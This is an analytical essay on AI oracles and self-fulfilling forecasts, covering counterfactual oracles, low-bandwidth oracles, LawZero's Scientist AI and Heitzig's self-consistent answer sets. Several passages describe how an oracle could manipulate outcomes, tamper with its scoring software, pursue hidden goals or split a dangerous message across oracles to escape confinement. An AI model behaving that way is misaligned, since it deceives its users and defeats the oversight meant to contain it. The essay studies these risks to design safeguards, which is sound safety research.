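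Software also has to score the answer without human help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Askers can commit to running such a test in advance. *Contest*, a forum post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions, describes a funder who wants to know which research team to back. The funder promises that if it doesn't see the answer, it will pick two teams at random, fund both and compare them after a year. It then asks which team would most consistently outperform the others.

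### Versions without a reward

Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward at all, or whether a system that merely predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a sequence predictor is enough. The system receives a history of observations and past predictions, and has to predict the next observation. After an erasure, the history also contains a special symbol, e. The system always predicts what would come next if e had just appeared, even when people are about to read the prediction. This works if, once e has appeared, the next observation has the same probability whatever the system predicted:

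P(next observation | history, e, prediction) = P(next observation | history, e, any other prediction).

A system with a good causal model of the world could condition on the erasure directly, without using the symbol. Armstrong also generalises the method to systems that act. Designers label a route of influence, such as a shutdown button, as off limits. The system then chooses its action as if that part of the world would behave as it does under some default action.

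Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives a plainer description in machine learning terms. An erasure means that today's question has become a training example. The software compares the oracle's answer with the recorded outcome, using a simple measure of distance, and adjusts the oracle. The answer must not influence the outcome, and the oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it.

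Unlike old records, erasures can also distinguish a system that allows for its readers' reactions from one that ignores them. If a system in regular use forecasts 57.1% and its forecast is erased, A gets 60% and the system loses points. Rubi and Johannes note that this trains a model to answer as if its prediction will stay hidden, even when that is unlikely.

The choice of which forecasts to erase must be unpredictable. Dai quotes Christiano's argument that if the learner can't tell which questions will become training examples, those questions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on one set carries over to the other. If the newspaper instead erased every hundredth forecast, a system able to count could be accurate on those and give any answer on the rest. But Christiano's argument guarantees only that the system behaves the same way on both sets, and the same answer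 may be right for an erased forecast and wrong for a printed one.

Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe, partly because training may not produce a system that wants what the reward was meant to encourage. A system that cares about giving accurate answers and one that cares about the score the software computes behave identically until they have a chance to tamper with the software. In the comments, Alex Turner compares relying on hard-to-hack software to relying on a strong box, because in both cases the system is still looking for ways to hurt its users.

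A system might also care about its scores on later questions. It could then benefit from being read today, since a published forecast might make next month's elections easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assumption. Commenters on Dai's post broadly agree that most common training algorithms reward a system only for its answer to the current question, but that repeatedly selecting the systems with the best long-run records would favour those that look ahead.

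### How often to erase

The erasure probability does not change which answer is best, as long as it is above zero, because it multiplies every answer's expected reward equally. It does affect how fast the oracle learns and how many answers people lose.

| | Erase 1% | Erase 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needed for 1,000 scored answers | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers lost to the people who asked | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
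| Average number of bad answers people read before one is scored | 99 | 9 |

The last row is the reason not to make erasures extremely rare. If the oracle develops a new fault, people will keep reading faulty answers until an erasure reveals the fault and the scoring software can correct it. Frequent erasures are tolerable for a system that forecasts thousands of deliveries a day. For an election held every four years, a 1% chance of erasure would give one scored forecast every 400 years on average, so the oracle would have to learn nearly everything from other questions. Rubi and Johannes count the time and expense as drawbacks of the method, along with the useful information the oracle loses by never learning from the answers people read.

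### Picking from a short list

People always read the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's **low-bandwidth oracle**, and the outcome they see afterwards determines its reward, but it can only choose from a list of answers fixed in advance. The designers leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. If they want general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that.

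For instance, the list might contain five companies, and the unstated question is whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle named. Naming the winner earns 1, naming the company in third place earns 0.5, and naming the one in last place earns 0.

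Limiting the oracle to a list of five harmless names doesn't remove the self-reference, and neither does limiting it to yes or no. Suppose a large company would probably come first if the oracle gave no answer, and a small one would probably come fourth. Buyers can easily push up the small company's price, so it is almost certain to win if the oracle names it. The oracle therefore gets the most reward by naming the small company, whereas the counterfactual oracle would name the large one.

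The low-bandwidth design can handle some questions that are hard to score automatically, because people can see what happens and judge it themselves. To ask which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project, then rewarding the oracle for the difference, even if the judgement is subjective. Here too the answer may help make itself true, since a team may work harder or attract better staff because an oracle picked it.

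Splitting a long answer between several such oracles can defeat the purpose of the list. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but the question has 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check either half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply a harmless-looking half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want to score each oracle's answer and shut that oracle down before consulting the next.

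### A forecast for a world the reader isn't in

The counterfactual oracle gives the newspaper a forecast of 60% for A, the newspaper prints it, and A gets 56%. Heitzig thinks this defeats the purpose of asking. Someone who reads the answer was never in a world where nobody reads it, because they already intended to read it when they asked. The answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what they come to believe.

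Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company's profit was between 0 and 25. If the prediction was published, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted amount. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones. The formula implies that the average squared error for published predictions levels off at about 19. Further training can't reduce it, because the network is already giving the answers that earn the most reward.

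| Example | Counterfactual answer | Result once people read it | Self-consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poll | 60% | 56% | 57.1% |
| A company that would have made 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Heitzig's founder | 40% | about 31% | 10%, 80%, 90% |

The founder's 40% is Heitzig's figure for an oracle that declines to answer, which I treat as the case where nobody reads the answer. In each row, the counterfactual answer is wrong by exactly as much as reading it changes the outcome. An operator can therefore recognise the problem when the erased forecasts are accurate but the published ones on the same kind of question keep missing in the same direction.

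Armstrong suggests measuring a prediction's influence before anyone reads it, by comparing what the system predicts when it assumes its answer will be erased with what it predicts otherwise. Without that assumption, the system looks for a self-consistent answer. For the poll, it predicts 60% with the assumption and 57.1% without it, a gap of 2.9 points, but printing 60% would move the vote by four points. For the company, the gap is 4.5, but publishing the prediction of 6 would raise profits by only 1.8. In these straight-line examples, the gap is smaller than the influence of a self-undermining answer and larger than that of a self-affirming one. A large gap is still a useful warning that the question needs care.

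How much the objection matters depends on the question. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the answer, so the correct answer is the same either way. The same is roughly true of a private forecast whose reader can't affect the outcome, such as a hospital manager's forecast of how many people will catch flu this winter.

For other questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. An engineer deciding whether to repair a dam needs to know how likely it is to fail if nobody gets a warning. A company could also ask what design its engineers would produce after a year's work, and promise to give them the year if the answer is erased. If it isn't erased, the company gets the design without the engineers having to do the year's work.

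The poll is harder because the newspaper wants to print a number that will be right. It can sometimes get one by choosing what happens after an erasure, as the research funder did. It could ask, "What share will A get if we print 57%?", and commit to printing 57% even if the answer is erased. Voters would then see a forecast of 57% even if nobody read the answer, so the oracle answers 57.2%. The editor reads this privately, sees that 57% is close enough, and prints it. But if the answer is erased, the newspaper has to print a number nobody has checked.

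I think Heitzig is right about forecasts published to inform the public whose behaviour they describe, but not every question whose answer people read asks for such a forecast. Heitzig accepts that people will read the answer and proposes looking for one that will still be true after they do.

### Asking again after an erasure

Suppose Monday's forecast is erased and the editor asks again on Tuesday. Tuesday's answer will probably appear in print. If the oracle anticipates this on Monday, it will forecast an election in which voters have read Tuesday's answer. The newspaper wanted the expected result given that both answers are erased, but Monday's oracle reports the expected result given only that Monday's answer is. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure.

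Suppose the editor in the poll example will ask only once more. Tuesday's answer will be 60%, and printing it would give A about 56%, so that is the best answer on Monday. If he is willing to ask twice more, the best answer is about 57.6%. The newspaper got the same numbers by repeatedly correcting its forecast. If he will keep asking until he gets an answer, and every day's oracle answers alike, the only answer that works is the self-consistent 57.1%. In the founder's case, 10%, 80% and 90% would all work again, so the oracle could give any of them.

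This would make the published forecasts more accurate, so it could look like an improvement in the newsroom. It would also distort the records of erased forecasts. A's results after an erasure should be what she gets when voters see no forecast, but they would now depend on what the newspaper printed a day later.

The software would have to block related questions, as well as exact repeats, until the votes are in. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and so to rephrase any whose answers were erased. An editor who can't ask for A's share of the vote might ask whether she will win by more than ten points. The newspaper gains little by asking again. With a 10% chance of erasure and one repeat, it ends up without a forecast 1% of the time, and it could get the same result by setting the chance at 1% and never repeating.

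Another idea is to have the oracle assume that an erasure will also destroy every later answer. Repeats would then do no harm, but the oracle would be forecasting a strange world in which the editor keeps asking and never gets a reply. That world might differ in unintended ways from an ordinary week without a forecast.

### Several oracles at once

The same thing can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own prediction, but accounts for people reading the other one. The two predictions are in equilibrium only if they are self-consistent.

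Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and voters react to the average of the forecasts they see. If the *Herald*'s oracle predicts that the *Gazette* will print 60%, its best answer is 56%, because that would be the result if voters saw only the *Gazette*'s forecast. The *Gazette*'s best answer is then 57.6%, and so on until both newspapers print 57.1%. With the voters who care only about who is ahead, no forecast is self-consistent, but the two oracles can give stable answers that differ. If the *Herald* prints 45% and the *Gazette* 55%, each forecast correctly predicts the result if voters saw only the other one.

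Neither newspaper would find a fault in its own records, because its erased forecasts would match the results. The warning sign is that its *published* forecasts match them too. On a question where readers react to the forecast, a counterfactual oracle working as intended should publish forecasts that miss by the size of the reaction. If they don't miss, some other forecast is probably causing the same reaction when the oracle's own forecast is erased.

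A comment on Dai's post points towards a fix in which everyone uses the same random number generator, so that all the oracles' answers are erased at once. Two newspapers could agree to this, but rival AI companies would have to reveal which questions they were asking, and they would all be left without answers at the same time. The fix also wouldn't cover human forecasters or an oracle that nobody else knew about.

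### Imagining that the oracle doesn't exist

Designers could have the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist. But Rubi and Johannes point out that being asked an important question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. If the oracle assumes that it doesn't exist, it will predict that they build another one and ask that instead. The replacement would reason the same way about its own replacement, and the chain ends only when it reaches a self-consistent answer or runs out of computing power.

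The operator might see a poll forecast of 57.1% when the figure without any forecast should be 60%. If the oracle explained its reasoning, it might mention the influence of a forecasting service that nobody has built.

Rubi and Johannes consider setting the question in a world where oracles are impossible. This would stop the chain, but that world would be very different from ours. They think predictions about it might still include useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the development of advanced AI. The definition of an oracle is also unclear, since people make self-fulfilling forecasts without any machine, as in a market bubble. Nobody knows how to train a system to answer under this premise. A newspaper can erase a forecast and wait for the votes, but nobody can observe an election in a world without oracles. With no outcomes to check against, training might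 favour imaginary worlds that are easy to predict over ones that are accurate.

They also suggest replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a much simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simple one's answer. This prevents the chain and keeps the imagined world close to ours, but the result depends on the replacement. In the poll, if the replacement gives 50%, the real oracle predicts 60%, and if it gives 55%, the real oracle predicts 58%. For the founder, a replacement that gives 10% leads to an answer of 10%, and one that gives 90% leads to 90%. Whoever chooses the replacement can therefore choose the founder's answer, so the oracle should not choose its own replacement.

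### Premises the training data rules out

Users can also tell an oracle in the question to assume that nobody will read its answer, without actually erasing any answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "Scientist AI", a system that builds theories to explain its data and uses them to answer questions, without pursuing goals. Users can ask how likely an event is, assuming that the system's output has no influence on the world, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. The system keeps no memory between questions, so that it can't build up a plan across them.

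A premise may contradict what the system has learned. For instance, the newspaper might ask for A's share assuming nobody sees the forecast, in a prompt that also includes tomorrow's front page with the forecast on it. The probability of an outcome Y given a premise X is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of X. If the system is certain that X is false, the result is zero divided by zero, and every answer fits its training equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could then determine which answer the system gives.

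The operator would get a precise, ordinary-looking number. Asking several separately trained copies of the system, or rewording the question, might reveal the problem. If nothing in the data determines the answer, there is no reason for the replies to agree, although copies with similar training might agree by accident.

Bengio and colleagues propose that a guardrail, a separate check on the system's inputs and outputs, should reject questions with impossible premises. It could also reject premises whose probability is below some small threshold, especially where a mistake could do harm. Such a threshold may rule out the counterfactual questions themselves, because "nobody will read this" is an improbable premise when a system's answers nearly always reach a reader. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the guardrail would reject the premise for a system that gives it a probability of one in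 10,000. Real erasures would help because they keep the premise possible and supply data about what happens when it is true.

The 2025 proposal also uses a second copy of the system to estimate what would happen if people saw the answer. This estimate doesn't change the answer. In the poll, one copy would give 60% and the other would estimate that A would lose four points if the newspaper printed that figure. Bengio and colleagues give influence over elections as a reason to withhold an answer, so the newspaper might get no forecast. Their 2026 design still draws on disconnecting an oracle from the effects of its answers, but applies this mainly to training.

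## Asking for an answer that still holds once it is read

A newspaper that wants to print an accurate forecast has to allow for the effect of printing it. In 2026, LawZero (the non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded) and Heitzig both published ways for an AI system to do this. LawZero's design looks for a single answer that will still be right after people have read it. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of answers, because he doesn't want the oracle to choose between answers that would all come true.

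### A predictor and a separate publisher

LawZero's Scientist AI has two main parts. The **Predictor** takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's plain-language account of the design, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a sample output of 5%. The **Scaffold** is ordinary code around the Predictor that controls which answers, if any, reach the user.

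Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting beliefs and a fixed collection of data. Facts are separate from claims in the data. An official vote count appears as a fact, but a printed forecast appears only as a record that a certain newspaper printed it on a certain day. The Predictor gives a separate probability to the statement that the forecast was right.

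Bengio and colleagues also include a variable for the answer that the Scaffold releases, and they treat releasing an answer as an intervention, because seeing a forecast gives you more evidence than setting one does. Suppose a bank's own analysts publish a 60% chance of a run. Anyone who sees this learns that the analysts probably found something bad in the accounts, and also that depositors are about to read the forecast. If the Scaffold sets the displayed figure to 60%, the figure is not evidence about the accounts, and it matters only through its effect on depositors. Causal modellers write the premise that the figure was set this way as do(released answer = 60%). In the design, this premise can change the Predictor's estimates of later events but not of anything that has already happened.

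The Scaffold can therefore test an answer before releasing it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest asking the Predictor how likely the event would be "if you were to output q", for several values of q, while accepting that it may in fact give some other answer. The replies amount to an estimate of the reaction function, f. A released answer should then satisfy

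q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)),

where y is the statement in question, x is the background information and Q is the Predictor's probability. In the poll, where the forecast is a vote share instead of a probability, the Scaffold would reject 60%, because the Predictor expects A to get 56% once that figure is in print. It would accept 57.1%.

This is the earlier self-consistency condition with the Predictor's estimate in place of the real f. If the Predictor wrongly estimates that voters ignore polls, 60% passes the test, but A still gets 56% when the newspaper prints it. The test compares the Predictor's estimates only with one another, so it can't detect a mistake about how voters behave.

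### Several answers, or none

When several answers satisfy the condition, the Scaffold picks one using rules that people wrote and can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, so a Scaffold instructed to avoid bank runs would release the 10% forecast.

In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues, who also work at LawZero, suggest instead choosing the answer without considering the consequences, for instance by picking the one that "commits the least about the future". If that means the answer closest to 50%, the Scaffold would release 60%, and a run would be six times as likely as under the other rule. The footnote's approach keeps preferences about the world out of the system. The later paper deliberately includes them, but in readable code instead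 of the Predictor's learned weights, and its approach is clearly better for a bank.

If no answer satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release whichever comes closest. In the example of the voters who switch sides at 50%, it would release 50% and A would get 45%. A reader couldn't tell this from an answer that holds unless the Scaffold also showed the five-point gap.

The Scaffold refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would lead to harm, not merely because no answer is self-consistent. The designers specify a harmful event, H, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once assuming that the Scaffold releases q and once assuming that it releases nothing. If releasing q raises the log-odds of H by a chosen threshold or more, the Scaffold outputs only "noprediction". In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor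 puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to the harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Using them makes the rule much stricter about rare harms. With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.70 to the log-odds, but release one that raised it from 50% to 51%, which adds only 0.04.

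A self-defeating warning can easily pass this test. Publishing the estimated chance that a dam will fail makes the failure less likely, so the Scaffold has no reason to withhold the estimate. It would also release the election forecast, unless the designers counted influencing voters as a harm. Under the 2025 version of Scientist AI, such influence was a reason to give no answer.

The rule assumes that silence is safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. If a town is used to getting flood warnings from the system, people may take "noprediction" as an all-clear.

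The paper also leaves unclear which number users would see. Its definition of harm assumes that the Scaffold has found a self-consistent q, but its formal definition of the guarded system releases Q(y | x), the Predictor's plain probability. That probability averages over the Predictor's predictions of what the Scaffold will release. If the Predictor predicted that the newspaper would carry no forecast, its plain answer for the poll would be 60%, and a system that followed the formal definition exactly would print that number.

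### Why the outcome can't train the same Predictor

Suppose the newspaper prints 57.1% and A gets 57%. Bengio and colleagues forbid using this success to train the Predictor, because scoring it on such results would reward it for making events easier to predict, as in the restaurant example. LawZero compares such a Predictor to a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

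The ban also covers less obvious routes. The developers can't save several versions of a Predictor and keep the one with the best record on live questions. They also can't reward it for consequences that it only predicts. If a training exercise simulates what follows a release, they must not let the final error change the Predictor's weights through the released answer.

The outcomes can go into a larger dataset, as ordinary records, for training a later Predictor. That Predictor will learn from a world that the earlier one influenced. This is much like repeated retraining, which tends to produce self-consistent forecasts rather than manipulative ones. Manipulation would become a danger again if live results determined which Predictors were kept from one generation to the next, and Bengio and colleagues also rule that out. A company that sells forecasts would find this rule hard to follow,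 since its customers would judge it on those results.

Bengio and colleagues use a toy example to explain what they want from training. A counter sits on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the released forecast for a step right is between 25% and 75%, the chance of that step equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A Predictor could steer the counter to +10 using only accurate forecasts, by giving a 75% chance of a step right whenever the counter was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above.

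They call a Predictor **consequence-invariant** if relabelling futures that the starting beliefs treat alike relabels its answers in the same way. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give a step right at −5 the same chance as a step left at +5. A Predictor steering towards +10 would give the first 75% and the second 25%, so it fails. One that kept returning the counter to 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image.

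Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. They also require the training process to respect the same symmetries, although a half-trained Predictor may not have them. The protection this gives depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper doesn't analyse. For a real bank, for example, there is no obvious symmetry that swaps a run with an ordinary week.

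### How much of the design is proved

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than an agreed limit. At every stage of training, this chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

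The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might do serious psychological damage to 100 people only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would surely be related, since a Predictor that misjudges one manipulative message will tend to misjudge others like it. The true share could therefore be enormously larger.

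| Status | Parts of the design |
|---|---|
| Proved | The posterior is consequence-invariant; the limit C × R holds if training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C |
| Assumed | C and R are small; the Predictor comes close to the posterior on the questions people ask; answers that are harmless one at a time don't add up to harm |
| Not worked out | An algorithm for separating facts from claims; a full formal treatment of "do" questions; what happens when several Predictors interact |

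The theorem helps little with the bank because it concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, but one published forecast could start a run. Releasing the 10% figure is safe only if the Predictor is right about how this bank's depositors will react to it. The theorem also doesn't show that released answers will be self-consistent.

The lack of any analysis of several Predictors also matters, because if two newspapers each had a Scientist AI, they would be reacting to each other's forecasts. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as work in progress, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

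### Reporting a set instead of choosing

For the founder's startup, a Scaffold with instructions to prevent business failures would release a forecast of 90%. A rule that preferred the self-consistent forecast closest to 50% would release 80%. An investor who dislikes hype might have written a rule that releases 10%. All three forecasts would be accurate once released, so whoever writes the rule decides how likely the startup is to succeed. If the system learned the rule by itself, nobody has written it down.

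Heitzig wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, C, without choosing one of them. The reaction function then gives the startup's chance of success for every *set* the oracle could report, including the empty set, which stands for giving no answer.

Heitzig shows that the obvious requirement, that f(C) be one of the values in C, is too weak. It ensures that the report allowed for what happens after it, but the set containing every probability from 0 to 1 always satisfies it. The single-value sets {0.1} and {0.9} satisfy it too, so there is no smallest answer and the oracle would again have to choose. The requirement also doesn't account for what readers do with a range. A founder who hears "10% to 90%" may settle on 85% and plan accordingly.

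A set is **strongly self-consistent** if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

This can be checked by working out what would happen for each subset C′ of C that a reader could settle on, including C itself and the empty set. Together, the results must be exactly the members of C. A reader then can't falsify the report by narrowing it down, and every value in the report would result from some way of reading it.

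There may still be many such sets, but one of them lies inside all the others, and Heitzig proposes that the oracle report that one. This least set exists because a larger set allows every reading that a smaller one does, and perhaps more, so the collection of results never shrinks as the set grows. A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a least fixed point whenever this is true. Unlike the theorems behind the 1954 papers on public prediction, it doesn't require reactions to be continuous. If nobody reacts to the answer, the least set contains only the ordinary forecast.

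### The startup, worked through

To apply this to the startup, Heitzig has to say how people react to a range. He assumes that they respond to its midpoint, m, and that its width, w, unsettles them and pulls the chance of success back towards 40%, the chance if the oracle gives no answer:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g is the reaction to a single forecast. The set then grows from the no-answer baseline:

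1. With no answer, the chance of success is 40%. The set is {40%}.
2. A reader of that set could settle on 40%, which would make the chance 31%. The set is now {31%, 40%}.
3. That set has four possible readings. No answer gives 40%, "40%" gives 31%, "31%" gives 23%, and "31% or 40%" gives 27%. The set is now {23%, 27%, 31%, 40%}.
4. The next round checks all 16 readings of those four values, and so on.

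The lowest value falls from 40% to 31%, 23% and 17%, approaching 10% but never reaching it. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which include any value that their members approach. If f is continuous, the growing set and its limits make up the smallest closed answer. This slightly loosens the definition, because readings of the report may come arbitrarily close to some of its values without equaling them.

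Heitzig's calculation gives a least answer containing every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It includes the self-consistent forecast of 10% but not 80% or 90%, because corrections from 40% lead down to 10%.

He also offers an even-handed version, which starts from both the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast, and grows in the same way. For the startup, it gives the whole interval from 10% to 90%.

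Putting these reports back into Heitzig's formula shows what they would do to the company:

| What the oracle reports | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| The least answer, with values from 10% to 40% | 22% |
| The even-handed answer, 10% to 90% | 41% |
| "41%" | 32% |
| "10%" | 10% |
| "90%" | 90% |

Giving the lowest answer nearly halves the founder's chances compared with giving no answer. The rule isn't biased toward failure, and would work the same way if the founder had asked for the chance of failing instead. As Heitzig intended, it leaves no way for a hidden goal to influence the answer, but the answer can still harm the person who asked.

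The even-handed answer leaves her about where she was, but she learns very little from it. The oracle could work out a much more precise figure, which is 41% if she takes the whole range at face value. But it can't tell her that figure, because doing so would lower her chance to 32%.

### When the answer is an interval

A set with gaps is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. He proves a simple result for them under these conditions:

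- The reaction to a single forecast is continuous, and it never falls as the forecast rises.
- The reaction to a range stays between the lowest and highest reactions to the single values inside it.

The least answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. For instance, the fictional company from the earlier test of a counterfactual oracle makes 6 if nobody sees a prediction, and repeated correction from 6 leads to 10.5. If readers respond to the midpoint of a range, the least answer is 6 to 10.5. A counterfactual oracle would report the lower end, and the upper end would come true if published alone.

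The startup example violates the condition on ranges, because the pull towards 40% is too strong for some very high forecasts. Heitzig attributes the gaps in the least answer to this violation. That explanation seems doubtful, because he notes elsewhere that gaps can appear even when both conditions hold, if the oracle may report sets that aren't intervals. If we require an interval anyway, his formula gives 10% to 40%.

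The answer is also very sensitive to the baseline when the baseline is near an unstable forecast. Suppose the conditions held and single forecasts affected the startup just as before. A baseline of 79% would give an answer of 10% to 79%, but a baseline of 81% would give 81% to 90%. So a two-point error in estimating what happens without a forecast could turn an encouraging report into a nearly useless one.

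Self-undermining questions fall outside the simple result, since the reaction falls as the forecast rises. The general construction still works. Here it is for the three kinds of voters from the earlier polls, assuming that they respond to the midpoint of a printed range. (For the voters who switch at 50%, suppose that A gets 55% if no forecast appears.)

| Voters | Least interval | Correct single forecast |
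|---|---|---|
| Drift towards the underdog | 56% to 60% | 57.1% |
| Drift three times as strongly | 0% to 100% | 54.5% |
| Switch sides at 50% | 45% to 55% | none |

With the mild drift, the newspaper could print "56% to 60%", and A would get 56.8%. The set is also an improvement in the case of the voters who switch, because it gives the newspaper something true to print when no single forecast would be true. With the strong drift, the set fails badly, because each round of corrections swings wider than the last and the interval has to include them all. It grows until the newspaper would print "0% to 100%", when it could have printed 54.5% and been right.

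Intervals also make the answer much easier to compute. If the oracle rounds outwards to whole percentages, there are only 5,151 intervals. Each round of the process either widens the answer by at least one percentage point or leaves it unchanged, so the process finishes within about 100 rounds. There are more than 10^30 *sets* of whole percentages, and checking every narrower reading of a large set would be infeasible without a shortcut. Heitzig proves a similar guarantee for forecasts of several numbers at once, where the oracle rounds its answer outwards to one of a finite list of shapes.

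### Reactions that nobody has observed

LawZero's test and Heitzig's sets both require the value of f for answers that the oracle never gives. Fornasiere and colleagues, like Heitzig, call estimating these values accurately an open problem. A fixed rule for choosing the report makes the problem worse, because if the newspaper's oracle always answers the same question in the same way, nobody can learn from the records what a different answer would have done.

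*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about LawZero's whole approach, raises the general form of this difficulty. It argues that a system that neither acts nor starts with causal assumptions cannot learn the right causal model from any amount of data. One commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

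The reply works less well for published forecasts than for most things. A forecast comes before the result and usually matches it, mainly because forecasters are good at their job. The order of events doesn't show how much of the result the forecast caused. People also disagree about the causes, as the conflicting findings on polls and voters show.

Bengio and colleagues suggest running small experiments in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. This answers the objection in principle, since someone has then acted and recorded what happened, even if the Predictor hasn't. The Predictor would still have to extrapolate from these experiments to elections and bank runs. A newspaper that forecasts hundreds of local contests could produce more realistic data by randomly varying what it prints. It could also erase a few forecasts, as a counterfactual oracle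 does, to measure the no-answer baseline from which Heitzig's sets grow.

Heitzig would also learn from real use in a way that LawZero doesn't allow. In his version, a network predicts what would follow each possible report, and a separate search finds the least fixed point. Training then compares the network's prediction for the published report with what happened. He requires that this training never adjust the network through the search's choice of report. This kind of learning from outcomes tends to produce self-consistent forecasts, so his exception may well be safe, provided that developers don't also select networks by their live results. The network would still get no data about reports that the oracle doesn't publish.

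### What readers do with a range

Strong self-consistency covers readers who narrow the report down to some part of it, but not readers who disregard it. An investor might take "10% to 90%" to mean that the oracle knows nothing about the startup, and invest elsewhere. Heitzig's formula includes such an effect, but its 0.6 is an assumption made for the example. If investors reacted differently to ambiguity, the same report could lead to a probability outside its range.

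The formula also assumes that everyone settles on the same reading, since it gives one chance of success for each. In practice, the founder may remember the 90% while her investors remember the 10%. She then hires people because she expects money that doesn't arrive, which could turn out worse than if they had all believed 10%. Extending f to cover combinations of readings is possible but would make it even harder to estimate.

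Even the baseline is ambiguous. Heitzig treats the empty set as a refusal to answer, and uses people's reaction to that refusal as the case where they have no information. But a visible refusal can be informative. If the oracle has rated every other company in the investors' portfolio and declines to rate this one, they may suspect the worst. The least answer is built up from this one baseline number, so starting from the reaction of investors frightened by a refusal would give a different report than starting from how they would act if nobody had consulted the oracle.

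### Who writes the rule

Heitzig's rule takes the choice of forecast away from the oracle, but the oracle's designers still have to decide which kinds of set it may report and whether it should report the least answer or the even-handed one. Heitzig accepts that choosing between these two answers is a real modelling decision. For the founder, it is the difference between a 22% and a 41% chance of success.

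Auditing, which Bengio and colleagues rely on, lets other people see such decisions and object to them. This is clearly better than a preference hidden in a network's weights, but a written rule can still favour somebody. Hardly anyone wants a bank run, so a rule that picks the forecast least likely to cause one should be uncontroversial. But if a rule picks the forecast most likely to make a startup succeed, the startup's competitors lose customers, though they didn't ask the question and may never see the rule.

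Heitzig presents his construction as something LawZero could use inside the Scaffold when several answers are self-consistent. He points out that it doesn't quite fit, because the Scaffold releases one number and his rule produces a set. He suggests that sets might be more useful in the harm check. If the designers would accept a 5% chance of harm, the Scaffold could release the answer when the estimates ran from 1% to 3%, withhold it when they ran from 20% to 40%, and pass the decision to a person when they ran from 1% to 20%.

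## Asking a language model what it will answer

Some questions are only about how the system itself will behave, unlike a forecast for a startup, which has to account for how investors will react. Suppose a bank uses a language model for customer support and wants to know how often the model would abandon a correct answer because a customer insisted it was wrong. The bank could ask the model. As long as the model's reply doesn't appear in the conversations it describes, the question has a correct answer, but the model may not be able to give it.

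Testing whether it knows takes four steps:

1. In a fresh conversation, the tester describes the situation and asks the model what it would do.
2. In other fresh conversations, the tester puts the model in that situation and records what it does.
3. The tester compares the forecast with the record.
4. The tester repeats the comparison with forecasts that could succeed without any self-knowledge.

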